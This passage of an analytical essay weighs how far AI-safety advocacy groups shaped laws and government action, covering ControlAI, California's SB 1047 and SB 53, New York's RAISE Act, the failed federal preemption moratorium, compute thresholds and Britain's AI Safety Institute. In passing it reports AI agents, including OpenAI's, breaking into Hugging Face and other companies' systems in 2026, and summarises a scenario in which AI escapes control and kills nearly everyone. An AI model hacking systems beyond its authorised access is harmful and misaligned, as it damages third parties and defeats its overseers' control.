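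#### The wrong people to persuade?

That refusal points to a problem with counting lawmakers. In Britain the government decides which bills get most of the parliamentary time, so a minister's private view may affect a proposal's chances more than a hundred signatures from backbenchers. Most of the people ControlAI has briefed aren't in the government. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted 530 meetings about AI between ministers and industry or its supporters, and about one for ControlAI.

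Backbenchers can still put pressure on ministers, and this is how one of the campaigns in lgonza's comparison succeeded. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which began in 2005, got 412 MPs to sign in support of a climate law. The government announced a bill 18 months after the launch, and it became law in 2008. But around 200,000 people had written to their MPs, more than 100 organisations had joined the coalition, and the campaign had 10 to 20 people working on Parliament alone.

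The post compares ControlAI with eight British campaigns and ranks it at or near the top for speed of recruitment. ControlAI gained about 8 signatories a month with roughly three staff working on Parliament. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, gained about 7 a month, and the Big Ask gained about 10. These rates are hard to compare because the campaigns asked for different things. Signing a parliamentary motion, as MPs did for the Big Ask, commits a politician to less than sponsoring a bill does.

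The comparison is also a poor guide to what signatures lead to, because lgonza chose well-known and fairly successful campaigns. A fairer test would take every campaign that had won the support of 100 parliamentarians in its first two years and count how many got a law passed. Support can also shrink. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak but 49 after the 2024 election.

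The clearest result outside Britain is in Canada, where one ControlAI employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. ControlAI says its work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on superintelligence, and its staff were among the witnesses. This looks like influence over the agenda, the stage at which Camp and colleagues thought lobbying might work best. But the hearings also included the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and ControlAI is the only source for the claim that its work led to the hearings.

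### How far along the chain the evidence goes

The evidence is fairly good for the early steps between an advocate's email and a law, and gets worse closer to the law:

| Step | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paying attention | Schiff and Schiff, about 7,300 state legislators | Stories and expert information raised engagement by 34 and 28 percent |
| Meeting someone senior | Kalla and Broockman, 191 congressional offices | 12.5 percent for donors, 2.4 percent for constituents |
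| Making a public statement | ControlAI's own figures | Nearly half signed after a meeting, with no comparison group |
| Supporting an existing bill | Camp and colleagues, two state legislatures | No detectable gain from lobbyists |
| Voting for a bill | *Lobbying and Democracy*, four policy areas | A modest effect, estimated from a model |
| Adopting a simple policy alone | Hjort and colleagues, 1,818 Brazilian mayors | Up 10 points among mayors who attended a talk |

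None of these experiments followed a bill from an advocate's draft to the final text, so experiments haven't tested the most important claim for detailed legislative work. Their results most weaken the case for groups that treat briefings as an end in themselves. A donor who sees a count of meetings should ask how many of those legislators later sponsored an amendment, spoke in a committee or changed a vote, and how many similar legislators did so without a meeting.

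Safety groups could collect some of this evidence at little cost. ControlAI has few staff and can't brief everyone at once, so it could choose at random which of the lawmakers who have agreed to a meeting to brief first. Before briefing the rest, it would send both groups the same statement and compare how many in each group signed. If 10 percent of lawmakers signed without a briefing and 48 percent signed after one, about 25 lawmakers in each group would normally be enough to detect the difference.

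Detecting an effect on votes would be much harder. If a briefing raised support for an amendment from 20 to 25 percent, a reliable test would need about 1,100 briefed legislators and as many unbriefed ones, and the House of Commons has only 650 members. Several organizations would have to pool their results from different legislatures and agree in advance on which votes to count. They would also have to leave some lawmakers unbriefed until after the vote, which would be hard for people who think the vote could help prevent a catastrophe.

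## Did safety groups cause the laws that passed, and why did others fail?

There are no experiments on whole laws, so the evidence has to come from the histories of particular bills. Encode, which Sneha Revanur founded at 15, can claim the most credit. It backed California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and it helped fight attempts in Congress to override them. Revanur gave a detailed account of this work in May 2026. She knows things that outsiders don't, but she also has a reason to overstate Encode's influence, because it needs donors.

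If Encode and its allies were decisive, their wording should appear in the bills, legislators should credit them, and opponents should treat them as a threat. The case that they were decisive would be weaker if the legislator would have written the bill anyway, officials reached the same ideas separately, companies dropped their objections once the text was weakened, or voters demanded action. A group can also change one clause of a law that would have passed without it, so it matters whether a claim is about the law or the clause.

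### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author. A "sponsor" is an outside group that backs the bill from early on, often supplies some of the text, and finds witnesses and supporters.

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of an AI safety bill in September 2023 and introduced SB 1047 the following February. Its sponsors were Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality. Encode and the Center for AI Safety were two of only three groups Dickens could name that write AI safety legislation, so they probably helped draft the bill, though sponsorship alone doesn't show who wrote which clause.

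The bill was much stronger than anything California has passed since. According to Bennett (2025), *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53*, it would have required developers to write a safety plan before training a model, be able to shut the model down, and have reasonable safeguards, which outside auditors would check. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state board to oversee these rules.

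OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against California's SB 1047, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*. Eight of California's members of Congress also asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said members of Congress had never lobbied against one of his bills before. The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

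The New Republic concludes that the letter from Congress worked, but this is hard to show. In the letter, members of Congress objected that the bill dealt with hypothetical dangers and largely ignored present ones such as deepfakes and discrimination. In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but objected that the rules should rest on an empirical analysis of AI systems and where they were heading. His objection only partly overlaps with the letter's. But a governor who gave in to pressure would also have offered a respectable reason, so the message doesn't rule out that lobbying influenced him.

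Newsom then convened a working group of three academics to do the analysis. One was Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047 and whose start-up is partly funded by Andreessen Horowitz. The group published its final report in June 2025.

Wiener had meanwhile introduced SB 53 as a much smaller bill, with whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Senate passed that version 37–0. He added the safety frameworks, incident reports and other disclosure duties in July, after the report came out, so the unanimous vote isn't evidence of support for them. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill again. The third sponsor this time was Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that works on AI safety laws.

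Bennett describes the July text as an attempt to carry out the working group's recommendations. Legislators changed it a good deal before the final vote:

| | July 2025 text, with the committee's amendments | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries that make an event catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Revenue of a large developer | Above $100 million | Above $500 million |
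| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Assessments of risks from internal use | Published | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Loss of control that a company must report | Causes death, injury or financial or property damage | Causes death or injury |
| Who can redefine a large developer | The attorney general | The legislature |

The change to incident reporting mattered in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in hurt nobody but arguably damaged Hugging Face's property, so under the July wording OpenAI might well have had to report it to California.

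Most of the changes favoured the companies. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the July bill outright. The state's chamber of commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. These groups had the clearest interest in a weaker bill, though this doesn't prove that they obtained each change. Supporters of a stronger law also gained something, because the lower death threshold makes the law cover more.

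Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat the company as complying with the state's rules because it had signed Europe's voluntary code. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

### How much of SB 53 was Encode's work

Revanur argues that SB 1047 had to fail so that SB 53 could succeed. In her account, the first bill got legislators used to the idea of regulating advanced AI, and Encode learned from it how to run a coalition and formed a working relationship with Wiener's office. The bill also caught Newsom's attention, which led to the working group, whose ideas on transparency and whistleblowers became the core of SB 53.

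The evidence that the veto led to the working group is strong, because Bennett gives the same sequence in an official document. The evidence that the sponsors caused SB 1047 is weaker. Wiener had published his outline months before the full bill, and he was already known for taking on hard fights over housing. He might well have written an AI bill without Encode, but it would probably have been different, because a state senator's office is unlikely to know which safety tests a developer can run or how to define the models a law should cover.

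The working group's report also makes it harder to credit safety groups with SB 53. Newsom's own experts, including a critic of SB 1047, had recommended more transparency, so he would have found it awkward to veto a bill that followed their advice. A legislator with no connection to Encode could have written a disclosure law based on the same report. If Revanur is right that SB 1047 led to the report, the safety groups may have had more influence through SB 1047, even though it failed, than through their work on SB 53.

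Her most useful claim is that having more safety specialists in the negotiations let Encode add a clause to the bill covering models that companies use only internally. The July text does cover internal use, and the subject has become more important because one of the models in the Hugging Face hack was unreleased. An Encode draft from before July with similar wording would be strong evidence for her claim. Even if the claim is true, Encode got less than the July text contained, since companies now send the state confidential summaries instead of publishing their assessments.

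Other accounts emphasize different people and companies. The New Republic focuses on Wiener, the companies and the governor, and mentions Encode's lawyer Nathan Calvin as someone who worked on the bill. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, blamed Anthropic for the wave of state laws. That doesn't explain the origin of SB 53 well, because Anthropic endorsed the bill two months after Wiener had added the main duties. The endorsement may have made it easier for Newsom to sign, since he could point to a leading AI company that accepted the law.

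Revanur credits the "leadership of our determined sponsors", meaning Wiener and the two New York legislators behind the RAISE Act. This makes her account more believable, because someone exaggerating Encode's importance would have had less reason to mention them.

Public demand explains less. Polls showed that voters liked the idea of regulating AI, so legislators risked little by supporting the bill. But few people in 2025 were choosing candidates based on AI policy, and voters weren't asking for specific provisions such as quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments.

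#### The subpoena

In 2025, while Calvin was having dinner with his wife, a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI. In it, OpenAI demanded "all documents concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", according to The New Republic. Revanur says Encode's staff worried that the company would get their texts and that their conversations with legislators would leak.

The subpoena may suggest that OpenAI took Encode's policy work seriously, but a lawsuit could also explain it. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plans to restructure, and Encode had filed a brief supporting his side. OpenAI also subpoenaed other critics of the restructuring, including groups with no part in SB 53, and said it wanted to know who was funding them. Encode could therefore have expected a subpoena even if it had never worked on a bill.

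The lawsuit explains the request for documents about SB 53 much less well. That request is decent evidence that OpenAI took Encode's lobbying seriously, but weaker evidence that Encode was decisive, because a company can overestimate its opponents or want to make their work harder. If OpenAI hoped to keep Encode quiet, it failed. Calvin made the subpoena public, and Revanur says it brought Encode more attention than the group had ever had.

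The sponsors probably got SB 53 passed sooner and influenced what it covers. We have much less reason to think that California would still have no law on advanced AI without them. If another legislator would have passed a similar law in 2026 or 2027, the sponsors brought the law forward by a year or two and added whatever clauses the other legislator would have left out.

### New York's RAISE Act

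Assembly member Alex Bores, who has a computer science degree, and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in early 2025. The New York legislature passed it that June, before Wiener added the disclosure duties to SB 53, so this first version can't have been a copy of California's law. It was closer to SB 1047, because it required reasonable safeguards and banned the release of unreasonably risky models.

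Newsom had already signed SB 53 when Governor Kathy Hochul had to decide on the RAISE Act. She signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. The rewrite removed the ban and the required safeguards, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

Much of the final text of New York's RAISE Act is identical to SB 53, and Hochul wanted it there. If Encode helped write SB 53, it also influenced the RAISE Act, mostly through its work in Sacramento. Its lobbying in Albany may have helped a stronger version through the legislature, but that version never took effect.

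The industry's main super PAC chose Bores as a target in his race for Congress before Hochul signed the act. It seems to have thought deterring legislators mattered more than attacking the groups that help them.

The legislatures in California and New York passed the bills that safety groups supported, but the governors decided how strong the laws would be. Governor Newsom vetoed a demanding bill and signed a mild one, and Governor Hochul turned a demanding bill into a mild one. Advocates who spend most of their time on legislators may be neglecting the governor, who also hears from the companies.

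### How the ban on state AI laws failed

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use President Trump's tax bill to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The moratorium was the top priority for big technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). The bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, so Democrats couldn't block it alone.

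Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had doubts about the moratorium, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, offered her a compromise. It would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Blackburn accepted, then changed her mind within about a day. She joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Susan Collins in sponsoring an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate passed the amendment 99–1 early on 1 July, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025).

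Senators were much more evenly split over the moratorium than the final vote suggests. Only Thom Tillis voted to keep it. Even Cruz voted to remove his own proposal, since senators had little reason to defend it once it was going to lose. In PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Cruz says the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn hadn't backed out. He had an interest in blaming the defeat on one person, but the arithmetic partly supports him. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to remove the moratorium, they needed only four Republicans to join them, and Blackburn and Collins were two of those.

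Neither Blackburn nor the people who may have influenced her were mainly worried about an AI catastrophe. In a statement quoted by StateScoop, she said the text could let big technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". Nashville's music industry wanted to protect a Tennessee law against AI copies of singers' voices. A mother who blamed a chatbot for her 14-year-old son's suicide had written to lawmakers. According to the Nashville radio station WPLN, Arkansas's governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, praised Blackburn for defending the right of states to regulate AI and called the result a win for Republican governors.

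Revanur says Encode and allied groups helped bring these people together. Encode's coalition includes bereaved mothers, Nashville singers and family-first conservatives, and so closely matches Blackburn's list. But singers and parents had their own reasons to lobby a Tennessee senator, and the music industry already knew how. Messages showing that Encode arranged the crucial meetings would support its claim much better than the fact that these people were all on the same side.

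Even a group founded to work on AI safety opposed the moratorium on other grounds. In Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill*, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the moratorium threatened protections for children, artists and consumers, with no federal rules to replace them. The safety groups seem to have been useful members of a coalition that won by raising other groups' concerns.

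#### The attempts since then

Republicans tried again that November to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), this time hoping to use the annual defence bill. On 2 December, House majority leader Steve Scalise admitted that the bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision but said they were still looking at other places, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Wiener told The New Republic that preemption kept coming back.

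Trump then acted without Congress. In December, he ordered federal agencies to sue states with "onerous" AI laws and to limit those states' access to some federal funds, according to Mollenkamp in *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*. The order can put pressure on states, but it can't repeal their laws.

When the White House published its own plan for a national AI law in March 2026, Republicans disagreed about children's safety, copyright and data centres, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026). Much the same subjects had divided them the year before. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* also attributes the 2025 defeat to opposition within the party. This supports Revanur's argument that the supporters of preemption never formed a coalition of their own. It also means their attempts might have failed even with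 much less resistance from safety groups.

Offers to supporters of AI safety in exchange for preempting state laws improved over time. The 2025 moratorium gave them nothing in return. In June 2026, a draft by Representatives Trahan and Obernolte combined federal rules for advanced AI with preemption for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models in exchange for overriding state laws, according to Reuters reporting relayed in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Defeating the moratorium probably helped produce the better offers, as did the hacks that summer and growing public concern, but nobody can say how much each contributed.

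### The chip bill that Nvidia opposed

Safety advocates lost on one proposal for the same defence bill, the GAIN AI Act. It would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. Americans for Responsible Innovation and Microsoft supported it, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025).

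The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the defence bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* mentions that the group and the conservative think tank American Compass had written to senators the month before, asking them to keep the act in the bill. The letter is weak evidence of influence, because the act was already in the bill and Microsoft wanted it too.

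The House version didn't include the act, so the negotiators who merged the two versions could drop it without making anyone vote against it, and they did in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) credits Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, was at the Capitol that day. But the White House also opposed the act, as Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* notes. Nvidia may have persuaded the president's advisers, or they may have wanted to allow the chip sales anyway. In either case, a Republican Congress was unlikely to force the issue on a Republican president.

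The defence bill still contained a good deal of AI policy. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT has happened in this annual bill, and the December 2025 version had a title on AI and other new technologies. Attaching a provision to the bill is therefore a sensible tactic, but it works badly for provisions that a powerful company and the White House both want to stop.

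### The safety bill that one senator blocked

On 29 September 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill requiring safety reviews. Developers of the most advanced models would have had to give a new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department access to each model at least 45 days before release. The board would also have set enforceable technical standards. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Warner said the bill was as "pared down as possible" and that Cruz objected.

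Warner had asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill at once if no senator objects. His bill didn't even have a number yet, so he can hardly have expected it to pass, but the request forced a Republican to object in public five weeks before an election. Because a single objection was enough to block the bill, its failure doesn't show how many senators would have voted for it.

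Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He said Congress shouldn't act hastily, and that any federal standards must also deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He was working on his own bill about catastrophic risk with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader, John Thune. But those talks had stalled too, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), and Cruz said a committee couldn't take up the bill until after the election.

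The White House wasn't pushing for a law either. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had reported two weeks earlier that Trump still opposed regulation. On the day of Warner's request, Trump met the heads of the big AI companies, who signed voluntary commitments with him. He called them "outstanding people" when asked why the public should trust them to regulate themselves.

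This was a fair test of part of Green-Lowe's plan to have a bill ready for a crisis. AI agents had been breaking into companies' systems all summer. Warner said every member he had spoken to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act, and Republican Senator Josh Hawley called for mandatory testing the same day. The text of Warner's bill was finished, but there was no agreement on preemption or on who should hold the new powers, and a better draft from a safety group wouldn't have produced one. The test was incomplete because nobody had died. Senator Brian Schatz, who cosponsored the bill, said the Senate should come back before the election if a catastrophe happened.

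Warner promised to keep pushing his AI safety bill after a Republican objection. The Senate did pass two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

### Why blocking is easier than passing

These histories cover seven attempts to change the law: SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act, the moratorium, preemption in the defence bill, the GAIN AI Act and Warner's bill. SB 53 and the RAISE Act passed, after legislators or a governor had removed the parts that companies disliked most. The other five failed, including all four in Congress, although technology companies wanted two of those four and safety advocates wanted at least one of the others. Baumgartner and colleagues found the same advantage for the status quo across 98 issues. Opposing change seems to have helped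 more than having money, though famous fights aren't a random sample and plenty of less controversial AI provisions have passed.

A simple example shows why. Suppose a bill has to get past five people or groups who can each stop it, and each has a 70 percent chance of agreeing. Its chance of passing is

0.7⁵ = 17 percent

If supporters make one of the five certain to agree, the bill's chance of passing rises only to 24 percent (0.7⁴), but if opponents fully win one over, it falls to zero. Blackburn and Cruz each had roughly this power to block in their fights. One doubtful senator can therefore help a small safety group stop a bill more than one enthusiastic senator can help it pass one.

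This also makes it easy for groups to take too much credit for blocking preemption. If nine out of ten attempts would fail anyway, a group that opposes all ten can tell its donors it won nine times without having caused any of those failures. The moratorium is the strongest case for real influence because a handful of Republicans could have decided it either way. The later attempts are weaker cases because Republicans hadn't agreed on them among themselves.

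Safety groups also have to block preemption every time. If its supporters make two attempts a year, each with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds within five years is 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The status quo would then favor supporters of preemption, because safety groups would need a new act of Congress to restore the states' powers, and a single objection or a presidential veto could stop it.

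## What expert advice and strategic research changed in national governments

A president or prime minister can set up an institute, commission a report or issue an order without winning a vote. Expert advice should therefore be more likely to influence them than a divided Congress, for much the same reason that a short talk influenced Brazilian mayors. But the next leader can undo the decision just as easily.

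### How the compute threshold got into law

A regulator has to say which AI models a rule covers before anyone knows what those models can do. Training computation is a rough guide, because models that use more of it have tended to be more capable, and a developer can estimate it in advance. For a standard language model, the usual approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

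where tokens are words or pieces of words. A model with one trillion parameters and 16.7 trillion tokens of training data would need

6 × 10¹² × 1.67 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶ operations

In July 2023, Markus Anderljung of GovAI and many co-authors, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper gave 10²⁶ operations as an example of a threshold that a legal definition might use. Less than four months later, President Biden's order used the same number, covering any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations" (quoted in Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³.

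The matching number may reflect influence, but two groups that wanted to cover the next generation of models could have picked it separately, because it is a round number a few times above outside estimates for GPT-4. The idea also reached Washington through companies. Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that the amount of computation was the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence.

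The White House seems to have settled on compute fairly late. The voluntary commitments it announced in July 2023 applied to models more powerful than those on a list that included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The executive order issued three months later used a compute threshold instead of the list. Researchers may have persuaded officials in between, or the lawyers may have needed a more exact definition for a legal duty than for a promise.

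The evidence about the people involved is better. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, had written a paper in 2020 that treated computing power as one of the three main inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had helped draft the order, and that the order's reporting requirements matched RAND's priorities. RAND confirmed that its staff had taken part. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND's involvement is a documented link between researchers funded by a safety funder and the order's reporting requirements, but the link between any particular paper and the 10²⁶ threshold is still an inference.

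Two of the best-known papers on the subject came too late to have influenced the order. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Girish Sastry and colleagues, appeared in February 2024, and Heim and Koessler's paper appeared that May. Heim and Koessler wrote that the order used thresholds as they thought thresholds should be used, but this later agreement is not evidence that they influenced the order.

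| Document | Threshold | Evidence of a link to earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023 | 10²⁶, as an example | Starting point for this comparison |
| Biden's order, October 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological models | Same number, and RAND staff helped with the drafting |
| EU AI Act, agreed in December 2023 | 10²⁵ | Same idea, with a different number and wording |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 10²⁶ and a cost above $100 million | The order's wording |
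| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | The order's wording, reused from SB 1047 |

The link to Europe is weak. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 had no compute threshold, and negotiators added one to the final deal in December, weeks after Biden's order. But the two texts set different thresholds, and according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), computation used to fine-tune a model probably counts towards the EU's, while Biden's order left this unclear.

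The two governments' thresholds also served different purposes, with the EU regulating existing models and the White House preparing for future ones. The European Commission explained that 10²⁵ would cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. When Sastry and colleagues were writing, no publicly known model had reached Biden's threshold of 10²⁶, although one seemed to be above the lower threshold for biology.

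The link to state law is much stronger. Biden's order used the phrase "integer or floating-point operations", which is unusual because researchers nearly always write "FLOP", for floating-point operations. The same phrase appears in SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so their drafters almost certainly started from the order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Governor Newsom signed its definition into California law eight months later.

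Research on compute governance therefore probably influenced how governments decide which developers to regulate. But they could easily have chosen a different measure, such as training cost or number of users, and nobody has shown that using compute leads to safer decisions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that all these rules depend on figures the companies report themselves. The Commission can change its threshold without a new law, and the same paper cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶.

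### Rishi Sunak, Bletchley and the AI Safety Institute

In March 2023 the British government planned to leave AI to its existing regulators and pass no new law. By November it had hosted the world's first AI safety summit and opened a public institute to test the most advanced models. The order of events partly supports Leicht's view that safety advocates won over Rishi Sunak:

- **24 April.** The government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which was meant to build up Britain's own AI capabilities as well as make AI safe.
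- **24 May.** Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. The government's statement afterwards listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed.
- **7 June.** Sunak announced the summit.
- **18 June.** He chose Ian Hogarth to run the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had warned in the Financial Times two months earlier about a race to build "God-like AI".

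The money came before the May meeting, so the meeting can't have caused it. Hogarth's effect is easier to see. Under him the taskforce concentrated on the dangers of advanced models, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute. Jade Leung, a lead author on *Frontier AI Regulation*, became the institute's chief technology officer. She was one of several safety researchers who ran the institute as well as advising it.

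Other explanations also fit. The three visitors in May all ran AI companies, so they got access as businessmen as well as experts. Sunak might well have hosted a summit without hearing from any safety advocate, because he had a long-standing interest in technology and a summit gave Britain an international role after Brexit.

Without the advice Sunak got, though, it would probably have been a different kind of summit. The 2025 Paris meeting played down safety. MeriTalk contrasts the Bletchley Declaration, which had 28 signatories and focused heavily on safety, with the 2026 New Delhi declaration, which stressed "industry-led voluntary measures" and innovation. Governments with other priorities have held AI summits on other subjects, which suggests that the advice affected the summit's subject more than the decision to hold it.

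#### What they produced

The Bletchley Declaration was not binding, but both China and the United States signed its statement that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The summit also commissioned a scientific report on AI risks, led by Yoshua Bengio, which has continued as the *International AI Safety Report*. At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. SB 53 later required large developers to do this, although no document shows that Wiener took the idea from Seoul.

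Companies also agreed at Bletchley to let governments test new models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had still not given Britain's AI Safety Institute early access. By the end of that year, the British and American institutes had jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The British institute still needed the companies' permission, because Sunak had never given it the legal power to demand access. He had said shortly before the summit that Britain shouldn't rush to regulate.

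#### What survived

Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, rather than bias or free speech. The binding rules in Labour's manifesto would have gone further than Sunak did, but MPs were still asking for them in 2026.

The institute survived the change of government better than the summits did, because a new government inherits an institute's staff, budget and useful skills, while each summit depends on what its host wants. The institute is the strongest example so far of expert advice producing something lasting. Whether it has lowered the risk depends on what companies do with its test results, and they publish little about that.

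### President Biden's order and its repeal

Biden heard from companies, researchers and critics of technology while his staff prepared his executive order on AI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* describes a meeting in May 2023 with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and another in June with experts in San Francisco, few of whom were known for warning about extinction from AI. They included Fei-Fei Li, who later opposed SB 1047, and Joy Buolamwini, known for her work on bias in facial recognition.

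Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who oversaw the work, also told the Associated Press that he and Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, and that it gave the president plenty more to worry about. With so many influences on the order, RAND's part in the drafting is good evidence that it shaped the clauses on advanced models but poor evidence that it caused the order.

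The order ran to more than 100 pages, and most of it had little to do with catastrophic risk. It directed agencies on jobs, civil rights, privacy, immigration of skilled workers and the government's own use of AI. The part that mattered most to safety advocates required developers of models above the compute threshold to report their training plans, their protections against model theft and their safety test results to the government.

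Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. The line was 10²⁰ operations per second, combined with fast networking between the machines. At full speed, a cluster on that line would reach the training threshold in

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days

In practice, training would take longer because it never uses all of a cluster's capacity. Cloud companies also had to report foreign customers who rented enough computing power to train a model above the threshold.

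The order lasted less than 15 months before Trump repealed it, and its reporting system had barely started. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, so for much of that time the government could learn only about developers' plans and computing clusters. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it. The American AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up, stayed open after the repeal, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025.

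#### Whether executive power cost Republican support

The argument that Biden's executive order turned Republicans against AI safety policy starts with how quickly they reacted. Trump promised to cancel the order about five weeks after Biden signed it, and the Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise. In March 2024 a Republican-led House subcommittee held a hearing called "White House Overreach on AI". The order used a Korean War production law to demand reports on commercial software, which gave conservatives a reason to object even if they had no opinion about AI risk. If Biden had waited for Congress, the argument goes, some Republicans would have helped write the rules and had a reason to defend them. Leicht thinks AI safety came to look like Biden-era technology regulation, though he doesn't blame the use of executive power in particular.

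Defenders of the order can reply that Republicans objected more to its content and author than to its legal form. In their platform, they complained about "Radical Leftwing ideas" and harm to innovation. Trump has also used executive orders freely, including one against state AI laws. Some Republicans never changed their minds about regulating advanced AI. Senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed licences for it before the order, and introduced a bill to test advanced models after Trump had revoked the order.

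Waiting also seems unlikely to have produced a law. Congress had passed no such reporting rule in the year before the order, and it has passed none since. Without the order, Congress would probably have done nothing, so the order's drawbacks should be compared with those of inaction.

The Biden administration also created the American institute without Congress, but the Trump administration kept it, while the compulsory reports ended. The institute tested models under voluntary agreements with companies and could present its work as national security. Its survival is evidence that a president can act alone without always provoking the other party, and suggests that the order drew more opposition for compelling companies and carrying Biden's name than for bypassing Congress. But this is only one comparison, and the institute was also less visible, so the dispute remains open. The order's critics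 have a stronger case when they say that it improved safety very little for a policy that brought the subject into a presidential campaign.

### Essays and scenarios that officials read

Some strategic research tries to change how leaders think about AI without asking them to adopt a particular rule. The two best-known examples are *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025.

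Aschenbrenner argued that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by about 2027, and that companies' security was so poor that China could steal the results. He expected the US government to take over AI development in a project like the Manhattan Project. *AI 2027* describes month by month how an AI company automates its own research. In one ending, the United States keeps racing China and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the leading company slows down and keeps control of the AI, but a small group ends up with enormous power.

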